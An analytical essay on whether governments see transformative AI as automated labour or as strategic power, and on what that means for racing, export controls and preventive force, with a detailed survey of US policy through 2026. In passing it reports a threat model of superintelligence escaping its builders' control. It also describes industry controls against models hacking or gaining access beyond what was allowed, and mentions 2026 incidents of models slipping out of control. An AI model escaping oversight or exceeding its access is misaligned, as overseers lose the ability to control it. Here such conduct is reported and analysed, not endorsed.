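# How governments see transformative AI: as automated labour or as strategic power, and what follows for racing and the use of force

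## Two ways a government can see advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as translating, programming or reading medical scans. The systems that matter most in world politics are general-purpose models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and other data using many thousands of specialised chips. Governments buy these models, regulate them and compete over them, and how hard they compete depends partly on what their leaders think the technology will do. Some officials see AI mainly as a way to get work done faster and more cheaply. They expect the gains to spread and latecomers to be able to catch up. Others see it as a source of lasting military and political power over rivals. The two groups will disagree about how fast to build, whether to sell chips abroad and, at the extreme, whether to attack another country's data centres.

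People use the terms in this debate loosely. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper on competition between great powers, acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence has no agreed definition. Since September 2026, the US government has preferred "super intelligence" as its term for advanced AI in general.

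Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The term describes the consequences of AI, which may not match its abilities. AI that fell short of humans in many fields might still transform an economy, and a country might build AGI years before its factories and ministries learned to use it.

### Replacement, dominance, extinction

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of AI experts into three groups. The first two closely match the two kinds of official.

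The "replacement doctrine" is the labour-automation view that AI's main effect is to do human work faster and more cheaply. People who hold it can disagree widely about how much work. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to change jobs and create new ones, while Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that the price of labour will fall toward zero. They are grouped together because they don't expect a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a single actor seizing control over all others. They also expect labour and capital to still matter in the economy, even if most people take part only as owners and consumers.

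The "dominance doctrine" is the view of advanced AI as strategic power. In this view, AI systems first take over most of the research that improves AI. Human experts then no longer limit the pace of progress, so the leader's systems improve faster than the follower's and a small gap widens. The leader next uses those systems for cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. This eventually gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. It could then stop every other AI programme by threat or by force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues treat as a clear case of this view, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough if AI research accelerates sharply.

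Every step in that argument assumes that the leader can control what it has built. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine", or loss-of-control view, reject this assumption but accept most of the rest. They agree that superintelligence may come soon and would be overwhelmingly powerful, but they think it may escape the control of every government, including the one that built it, so they see no advantage in building it first. This view implies a joint halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement under which the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, and each gathers its own intelligence on whether the other complies.

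The taxonomy classifies experts rather than governments, based on what researchers, executives and essayists have written. Staff at ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company, wrote it. They end with an urgent call for international coordination, so they have a stake in how the options look. They also acknowledge that the groups overlap. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears in all three. He has written that democracies might turn a temporary AI lead into a durable one, and that AI will in the long run become too cheap and effective for human labour to keep its place in the economy. He has also put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, including through misuse and conflict, at 10 to 25%. Since one person can hold all three positions, a state with a finance ministry, a defence ministry and several intelligence services can too.

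### Five separate beliefs

The doctrines are bundles, and governments don't have to take a whole bundle. Five beliefs inside them can vary independently.

Racing here means developing AI faster than one otherwise would, sacrificing safety or other aims, in order to be ahead of a rival. Officials have little reason to make that sacrifice if they expect modest productivity gains, but strong reason if they expect AI to bring command of the world's economy. Large expected gains aren't enough on their own to cause a race, let alone a war. A cure for most cancers would be enormously valuable, but no country would bomb a foreign laboratory to find it first, because patients everywhere would gain from the discovery.

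Cheaper labour in one country can make its trading partners richer, but military power is relative, so officials who think about AI in military terms will count a rival's progress as their own decline. That can lead to a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), written for the research organisation RAND, describes a scenario in which the US government takes over AI development because it fears a catastrophe. Other governments, afraid of being left behind, start their own programmes, and an arms race follows.

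Experts are perhaps most sharply divided over whether a lead in AI would last. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, a state that races to get there first gains only those months. If the first to arrive stays ahead for good, almost any sacrifice to win looks reasonable, and the state in second place may feel that it has one last chance to act. It then has a motive for a preventive attack, which a state makes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A pre-emptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes to be imminent.) In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reported how more than 350 foreign policy specialists answered a related question. Some 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to develop frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. Only 10% gave an answer near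 the middle of the scale. However, the survey asked about concentration rather than whether a lead would last, and two countries could keep the frontier to themselves for decades without either getting decisively ahead of the other.

A government's options depend as much on when it expects advanced AI as on what it thinks is at stake. Segal explains in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier companies expect performance to keep rising predictably as models grow, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years, though other researchers are more sceptical. A government that believes the short estimate has no time to train a generation of engineers or negotiate a treaty with proper verification. A government that expects the change to take decades has time for both, and a country that falls behind can adopt or copy the technology, or find allies, before anyone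 needs to consider force.

Officials who think superintelligence would escape its makers no longer have a reason to race, since the winner would gain nothing. They still have a reason to use force, and may have gained a new one, because a rival's reckless project threatens them whether or not the rival can profit from it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that shares its authors with the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagines China on the verge of superintelligence. It suggests that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. Fear of losing control therefore favours a joint halt if the other side will join one, but may favour force if it won't.

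### Eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) separate similar disagreements. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems in the US government. They complain that confident advice about AI usually rests on an unstated forecast, and they propose three questions to make it explicit. Will progress continue to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", impressive in some fields, poor in others, and subject to limits? Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up after a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on using and copying what exists? With two answers to each, the questions define eight possible worlds.

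| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What Sullivan and Feldman draw from it for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project; export controls to the limit of enforceability; a restraint deal worth trying but fragile |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | A secure lead, a more measured pace, room for unilateral restraint |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | A defensive race; heavy investment in resilience; a US–China deal becomes more viable |
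| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | A brief window, for blocking others or for building defences; a better case for holding back |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | A long innovation race without emergency spending; export controls still valuable |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | A comfortable lead; attention to safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | A contest to spread American systems abroad; little return on secrecy or export controls |
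| 8 | No | Easy | No | A contest over deployment, like the one over 5G mobile networks |

The table shows how the right policy changes with the answers. World 7 differs from World 1 on the first two questions, and tight export controls, which are necessary in World 1, may be harmful in World 7, even though China is racing in both. The language of a race also fits worlds without superintelligence. An official who talks about beating China might have either World 1 or World 7 in mind, and the two call for nearly opposite policies on secrecy.

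Two of the three questions correspond to the beliefs about the prize and about whether a lead lasts. The third is about the rival's conduct, and its answer can change quickly. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World 2 into World 1 just when Washington felt safest. The matrix has no axis for control. They treat loss of control as a danger within the superintelligence worlds, and suggest adding an axis to separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence if superintelligence comes within reach, but that seems late to ask which kind it will be. They also write for American policymakers and count continued American advantage as part of success, so the matrix can't also describe how Beijing or Paris sees the problem.

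### Why the two views overlap

Automated labour enlarges the economy, and the economy pays for the army. That is enough to stop the two views from being true opposites, and some arithmetic shows how much depends on the growth rates. Suppose two states begin with economies of equal size, and one grows at 10% a year while the other grows at 3%. The ratio between them rises each year by a factor of 1.10/1.03, or about 1.068. The time it takes to double is

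ln 2 / (ln 1.10 − ln 1.03) ≈ 0.693 / 0.0658 ≈ 10.5 years.

If both spend the same share of income on their armed forces, the faster state then spends twice as much, even though no one decided on a military build-up. To keep pace, the slower state would have to double the share it spends. If AI adds only one percentage point of growth, so that the rates are 4% and 3%, the same formula gives about 72 years for the faster state's income to reach twice the other's. That is long enough for alliances, governments and perhaps the states themselves to change greatly.

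These rates are illustrative, not forecasts. If the slower state copies the technology after five years and grows at 10% from then on, the ratio stops rising at about 1.39. With a two-year delay, it stops at about 1.14. The gap doesn't close in either case, because both states then grow at the same rate. Laggards can therefore catch up in technology, as the labour-automation view holds, and still remain permanently smaller.

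The two views also overlap because automated labour can be a source of strategic power. Amadori and colleagues list the automation of key industries, and the explosion of production it might bring, among the routes to a decisive strategic advantage. Sullivan, in another *Foreign Affairs* essay, attributes to China a "theory of power" built on production, scale and control of critical inputs. A government with that theory could spend all its AI money on factories and still be pursuing strategic power.

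The two kinds of power still differ in how much time they give a rival to respond. Growth adds to a country's power over years and in the open, so a rival can respond by growing too. Officials think about force when they worry instead about a sudden lead in weapons or cyberattack, which a rival may not understand until after it has happened.

### Diffusion against the short lead

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the most sustained argument that officials should focus less on the frontier and more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or armed forces. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarises the thesis of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on a country's capacity to spread new technologies widely. He draws his cases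 from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan.

Britain's Industrial Revolution shows how the mechanism works. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributed Britain's lead to the gradual spread of iron machine-making and mechanisation through its whole economy, which the Netherlands and France did not match, rather than to the faster-growing cotton industry that most accounts emphasise. Iron machinery was what economic historians call a general-purpose technology, one with uses in so many industries that it can drive growth across all of them. The benefits of such a technology come late, after thousands of firms have learned to use it, and the country where most firms learn to do so pulls ahead. Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern. In a *South China Morning Post* interview, partly reproduced in the blog post *China vs. USA* (2026),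 he predicts that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades will settle the contest between China and the United States.

If Ding is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier is close to irrelevant, and a government that underfunds its schools and small firms to pay for it is making a mistake. Those who believe a short lead could be decisive reply that AI doing most AI research would let the leader compound its advantage inside a few data centres, without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise. Their case depends on that premise, and no earlier industrial revolution can test it, because iron machines did not design better iron machines. On a podcast of the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book doesn't claim to give an overarching explanation of why Britain became a great power, and only examines how technology contributed if it was the driving force.

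Diffusion matters again at the next step, though, because a better model has to be turned into working drones, interceptors and trained units before it can help defeat anyone, and armed forces tend to adopt technology slowly. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts at least five separate races between the United States and China. Two of these are to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy, and reaching the frontier first wins neither. Aschenbrenner argues that advanced AI would do this work as well, with robot factories producing interceptors by the thousand, but someone would still have to build the first of those factories, which requires steel, land and a power supply.

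Ding therefore has the better evidence for any AI that needs people and firms to put it to use, including all AI that counts as bounded under Sullivan and Feldman's first question. A short lead would be decisive only if AI research ran almost without people and its results could quickly be turned into force, and neither condition has a historical precedent. The second looks easiest to meet in cyberattack, because software doesn't need a factory.

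### Inferring what a government believes

Observers can't see a government's beliefs directly, so they have to infer them from speeches, budgets, trade controls, secrecy, military organisation and behaviour in negotiations. "A government" here is shorthand for the officials who decide, who may disagree among themselves. Statements are weak evidence, because officials can easily make them whether or not they believe them. Actions that require a government to give up a lot are better evidence, because officials who doubt a belief will usually avoid an action that benefits them only if the belief is true.

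Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments that believe the strategic-power view and governments that are sceptical of it are equally likely to give a speech about winning the AI race. The speech is then no evidence of which view a government holds. Suppose also that believers would ban a profitable export half the time, and sceptics one time in twenty. A ban then multiplies the odds that a government is a believer by ten, so an observer who had put the probability at 20% should raise it to about 71%.

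Speeches are also unreliable evidence of what officials believe, because officials may make them for their economic effects. Sullivan and Feldman point out that when senior officials call AI leadership a national priority, companies expect favourable rules and investors put in money. Talk of a race is thus an industrial policy that costs the government little, and a minister might use it without believing that AI will bring a decisive advantage. Private remarks are somewhat better evidence. Amadori and colleagues quote a press account of background conversations with President Biden's senior officials. In public these officials raised ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the reporters found them "unusually blunt in private" that what mattered was keeping China from winning.

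Budgets commit real money, but they can mislead about how a government sees AI because companies do so much of the spending. Segal puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Judged by the federal figure alone, Washington might seem hardly to care about AI. What the public money buys is more informative. Subsidies for hospitals and small manufacturers to adopt AI suggest that a government sees AI as automated labour, while classified data centres suggest that it sees AI as strategic power.

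Trade controls reduce a country's sales abroad and annoy its allies, so they are strong evidence that the government imposing them wants something, but it is less certain what. Sullivan and Feldman describe export controls and investment restrictions as in effect a subsidy to the American AI industry, so a protectionist could favour them without seeing AI as strategic power.

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) offers a rough checklist for secrecy and military organisation. It distinguishes AGI "as a product or service" from AGI "as a lever of power". Developers who treat AGI as a product answer to regulators and customers and work to product cycles, while those who treat it as a lever of power answer to a chain of command, work in secret and time their efforts by what rivals do. Max does not test these categories on a set of cases, but outsiders can partly observe the markers, and adopting them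 has drawbacks. Researchers who are not allowed to publish tend to leave, and a ministry that classifies its AI work cuts itself off from much of the talent.

The concessions a government offers in negotiations reveal more about how it sees AI than calls for talks on AI safety, which any foreign ministry can make. A government that accepted foreign inspectors in its data centres would show that it feared losing control of AI, or feared the rival's programme, more than it hoped to win.

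A government's willingness to make sacrifices for a policy shows that its officials care about the issue, but often not why. A ban on chip sales fits the strategic-power view, but it fits equally well with a fear that the rival will build something uncontrollable, or a plan to trade the ban away in a tariff dispute. A second policy can help separate these explanations. For example, a government that bans the chips but lets the same rival rent them in a data centre abroad probably isn't trying to deny it the technology. Restraint, too, is evidence of what a government believes only if it could have done otherwise. Most middle powers could not, meaning states with influence but no company building frontier models that match the American and Chinese leaders. (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records that scholars dispute the wider use of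 the term.) A state without the chips to train a frontier model will not race to build one, whatever its leaders believe about the technology.

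## The United States: the language of winning and the policies behind it

Washington was treating AI as a source of national power before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), addressed to the heads of the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Health departments as well as the defence and intelligence chiefs. Biden called AI an "era-defining technology" and warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless the government used it for national security with "responsible speed", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He also wanted that use to respect civil rights and privacy.

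The memorandum gave agencies orders but no money, which only Congress can appropriate. It made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the place where companies could volunteer frontier models for government tests. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* traces the memorandum to an executive order on AI safety that Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order against state AI laws, he called what he had revoked an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

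### The Manhattan Project recommendation

In November 2024, a month after Biden's memorandum, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China, went much further. The first of its 32 recommendations to Congress was to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI strictly, as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

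According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commissioners wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give the programme a "DX rating", its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill a programme's orders ahead of others. The commissioners named no sum and, according to a Reuters report reproduced in the forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, gave no specific investment strategies.

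No other official American text comes as close to the strategic-power view, because the commissioners made acquiring AGI itself the goal. But they can only advise Congress. Dean Ball recalled in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that the recommendation lit up every AI policy researcher's phone at once. He later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which does not include the programme the commissioners had recommended.

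### Workers, data centres and science

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's position at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and hardly mentioned military power. He said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned other governments against strangling a new industry with rules. Vance compared AI with the steam engine and promised a "pro-worker growth path", saying that AI would make people more productive and would never replace them. This is a mild form of the labour-automation view, some distance from Altman's writing about the falling price of labour. The speech committed no money and had no legal force.

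The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It opened by describing a race for global dominance, then covered regulation, data centres and exports. The promise to workers reappeared as a "worker-first AI agenda", which was mostly training and research into AI's effect on jobs. Such a plan isn't binding until the president or an agency acts on it, and on the day of its release Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI. A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarised the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership.

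Trump invoked the Manhattan Project in November 2025, in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needed an effort of comparable "urgency and ambition". But the work he ordered has little to do with building AGI. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets into one platform, where researchers can train models for particular sciences and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The Energy Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. Trump's stated aims included "workforce productivity" as well as national security.

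He named no sum, and the phrase "subject to available appropriations" occurs six times in the order. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the AI investment of American technology companies at over $500 billion a year, so even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in a single year, they would spend only about 1% as much. The government is funding a science programme and has left any race to AGI to private companies. The programme has a military side, since the Energy Department's laboratories also design nuclear weapons.

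### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the language of racing more literally. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy for his department, which the administration calls the Department of War. He told the military to become an "AI-first" force and to have new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend. A senior official was openly accepting less safety in return for speed, which is racing in the strict sense. But he wanted to speed up adoption. The 30-day target concerns how quickly soldiers get models that companies have already released.

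Hegseth also wanted every contract for AI to permit "any lawful use", which brought him into conflict with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure designed for suppliers that might give foreign adversaries access. He also threatened to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, replied that the threats were contradictory, because one implied that Claude endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. The company kept its terms. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, after which Anthropic went to court.

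Cutting off a leading supplier showed how much officials cared about preventing private companies from setting limits on military AI. The ban is harder to reconcile with a belief that a few months' lead in frontier AI will decide the balance of power, since anyone who believed this would hesitate to take one of the best models away from their own armed forces. But the armed forces lost less than it appears, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

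### Models that can hack

Six weeks later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to selected organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the danger.

The White House gave a fuller answer on 2 June in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. This executive order names no model, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), read it as a reaction to the cyber risks of frontier models. Much of the order is defensive. Trump gave officials 30 days to start strengthening the government's networks and to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share the software flaws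 they find and agree which to patch first. Officials also had to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI tools for cyber defence.

Under the part on frontier models, officials devise classified tests of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing. Testing was also voluntary under Biden, but the companies' main partner was a civilian institute. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so secret tests of what a model can attack are useful to it in both roles.

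In June the administration also took a much harder step, blocking foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national-security grounds, as the conservative news site RedState recounted in *Trump* (2026). Anthropic then cut off all its customers and called the affair a misunderstanding. The government had just disclaimed any power to license models, yet it had in effect told a company who could use its product, at a cost to American exports. Of Washington's actions in 2026, the block is perhaps the strongest sign that officials see frontier models as strategic assets. It is also consistent with a narrower worry that foreign hackers would use the models before defenders had patched their systems.

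The administration did not make the June scheme compulsory when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, another model with strong cyber abilities, in September. Officials have tended to calm fears about particular discoveries. In December they repeated their assessment that AI companies' recent findings about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Reuters, in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

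In November, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (interview carried in Al Bayan's *Trump and Xi Agreed to Keep Military AI Decisions in Human Hands*, 2026, in Arabic). Even a short lead of this kind has practical value, since whoever has the better model can find and fix flaws first. But it has to be won again with each generation of models, and it does not let anyone dictate terms to everyone else.

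### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace. Amodei warned in a long statement that AI was starting to speed up its own development and could outpace people's ability to control it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Trump replied on 14 September in a series of posts, which The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) reproduces at length. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

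Trump's posts around the slogan are mostly about money, though the slogan itself sounds like the dominance doctrine. He wrote in one that AI would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet, and in another, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Oil made some countries rich and influential, but none of them could use it to disarm every rival. Trump was also arguing with opponents at home. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August survey in which 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and Trump complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. His wish for easier permits gives him a reason to talk about China, whatever he believes about superintelligence.

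Fifteen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. The single-page Accord is wholly voluntary and sets no limit on how fast anyone may build AI. Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models in training and in use, including controls that stop them from hacking or gaining access to systems they shouldn't. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the controls work, and a board committee reviews the whole process. Trump had called an AI takeover a hoax, but the Accord includes precautions against models slipping out of their makers' control, a concern that the companies' incidents of 2026 had made hard to ignore.

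On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms mean the same thing in law for now. The order binds no private party, but it did ask for a draft of a new legal definition within 60 days. The change also makes official statements harder to interpret. An American official who speaks of a race for superintelligence may mean a system far more capable than humans, or a chatbot that helps citizens find government forms, like the one Trump ordered in a separate document that day.

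In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Hegseth is a member, and his under secretary for research is a vice chair. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers among those the Force will consult. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, and cites its methods and the Federal Reserve's as models for governing AI, so the prominence of intelligence and defence officials may not reflect a strategic-power view. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's brief ranges from financial services to farming and the water supply. The Force has 120 days to report on subjects that include the harm excessive regulation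 might do.

At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study risks to infrastructure, biological risks and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The reported charter raises the possibility of making such reports a legal duty, which would be the first real departure from companies policing themselves. Democrats such as Representative Lori Trahan object that a task force without backing from Congress has no lasting strategy.

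Both attitudes appeared again in the later months. In November the Justice Department created a task force of its own against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who might tamper with American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Trump told the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added, "we have to watch it" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). On 3 December the six companies agreed to a set of deadlines, though nobody has announced a penalty for missing them. They are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first meeting of the board committees by that day.

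### What winning would consist of

American officials use "winning" for market share, jobs and military superiority, often in the same sentence. They do have a theory of how market share leads to the rest. The Action Plan of 2025 opened with it, and it reappears on *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, beneath the words "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Whoever builds the largest ecosystem, meaning the chips and models together with the developers and customers who depend on them, will set the world's standards and collect economic and security rewards. (The plan had "military" where the website has "security".)

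A decisive strategic advantage depends on having something that others lack, so a government that expected one would want to keep its best systems at home. The Trump administration, however, wants to export the American "full technology stack, from chips to models to standards", to allies and partners. This is close to World 7 in Sullivan and Feldman's table, where catching up is easy and countries compete to spread their own systems abroad. Exporting AI and seeking a strategic advantage are compatible up to a point, since Washington can supply its allies while restricting what China may buy. It does restrict chip sales to China, with exceptions.

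Security at the AI companies is a better test. Someone who thought that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the rest would worry most about theft, because a stolen model gives the thief the whole lead at once. In the June order, Trump listed protection against theft among his aims but did not require the companies to take any security measures. Most of the controls in the Accord deal with models that get out of hand rather than with spies. Light regulation is little evidence either way, because an official who thought every month counted would also leave the companies alone to avoid slowing them down.

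Together, the policies suggest that most officials expect AI to bring large economic and military gains to whichever country has the biggest industry, but do not expect it to end the contest. The commissioners of 2024 plainly expected more than that, and Hegseth may too. The Cipher Brief article instead describes a United States chasing superintelligence "in pursuit of permanent dominance", by denying chips to China and through headlong private investment. This seems a fair account of what some companies hope for, but that pursuit is hard to find in the federal budget or in the rules for AI companies.

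Jobs come last among the administration's AI priorities. Vance's promise to workers has led to training schemes and studies, and the Genesis Mission has productivity among its aims, but the administration has no plan for the mass replacement of labour. The Cipher Brief article calls this a blind spot and asks for support on the scale of the GI Bill, the law that paid for American veterans' education and housing after the Second World War. An official who shared Altman's forecast about the price of labour would be working on a programme like that. The administration seems to hold neither the automated-labour view nor the strategic-power view in its strong form, and is preparing for AI to be a very big industry.

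### Who spread the race account

The strongest version of the race account came from outside government, in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024. Nobody else had set out the reasoning so fully. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, recommended it on social media that September, and the commission called for a Manhattan Project two months later, though the timing doesn't prove that the commissioners took the idea from Aschenbrenner.

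Aschenbrenner's argument about military power starts from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and months to prepare its defences. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but, he estimates, a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated researchers compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would bring at least ten years of progress at the old rate, so a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of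 tiny drones could sabotage them.

The arithmetic is sound if the compression is real, but the comparison is weak because the coalition's lead was in finished weapons and trained crews rather than in designs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report two further objections from other scholars. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others think espionage would soon eliminate any lead. Rendall and his co-authors add that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire even if the strike would have failed.

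Aschenbrenner wanted a lead over China partly to leave time for safety work. He expected the period around superintelligence to be very dangerous, and thought a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe without losing its lead, while a country two months ahead could not. He dismissed a treaty as "fanciful" because either side could break out too easily, so he saw a comfortable lead as the main hope for safety. Trump also wants America to lead, and says it is ahead of every other country "by a lot", but he treats requests to use some of that lead for caution as help for Beijing.

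Several of the people who spread the race account stood to gain from it. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time he published. Jacob Helberg, one of the 2024 commissioners, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* quotes him telling Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He later became an under secretary of state. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". According to The New Republic, Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft.

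*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, discusses the companies' role, and its subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers" in the US–China "AI Race". Rendall and his co-authors cite the paper for their statement that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. The companies have an interest in that narrative because it makes regulation, slow permits and antitrust cases look like help for the other side. But by September 2026 the narrative no longer depended on the companies. Amodei, Altman and Musk were asking for restraint, and the president used China as an argument against them.

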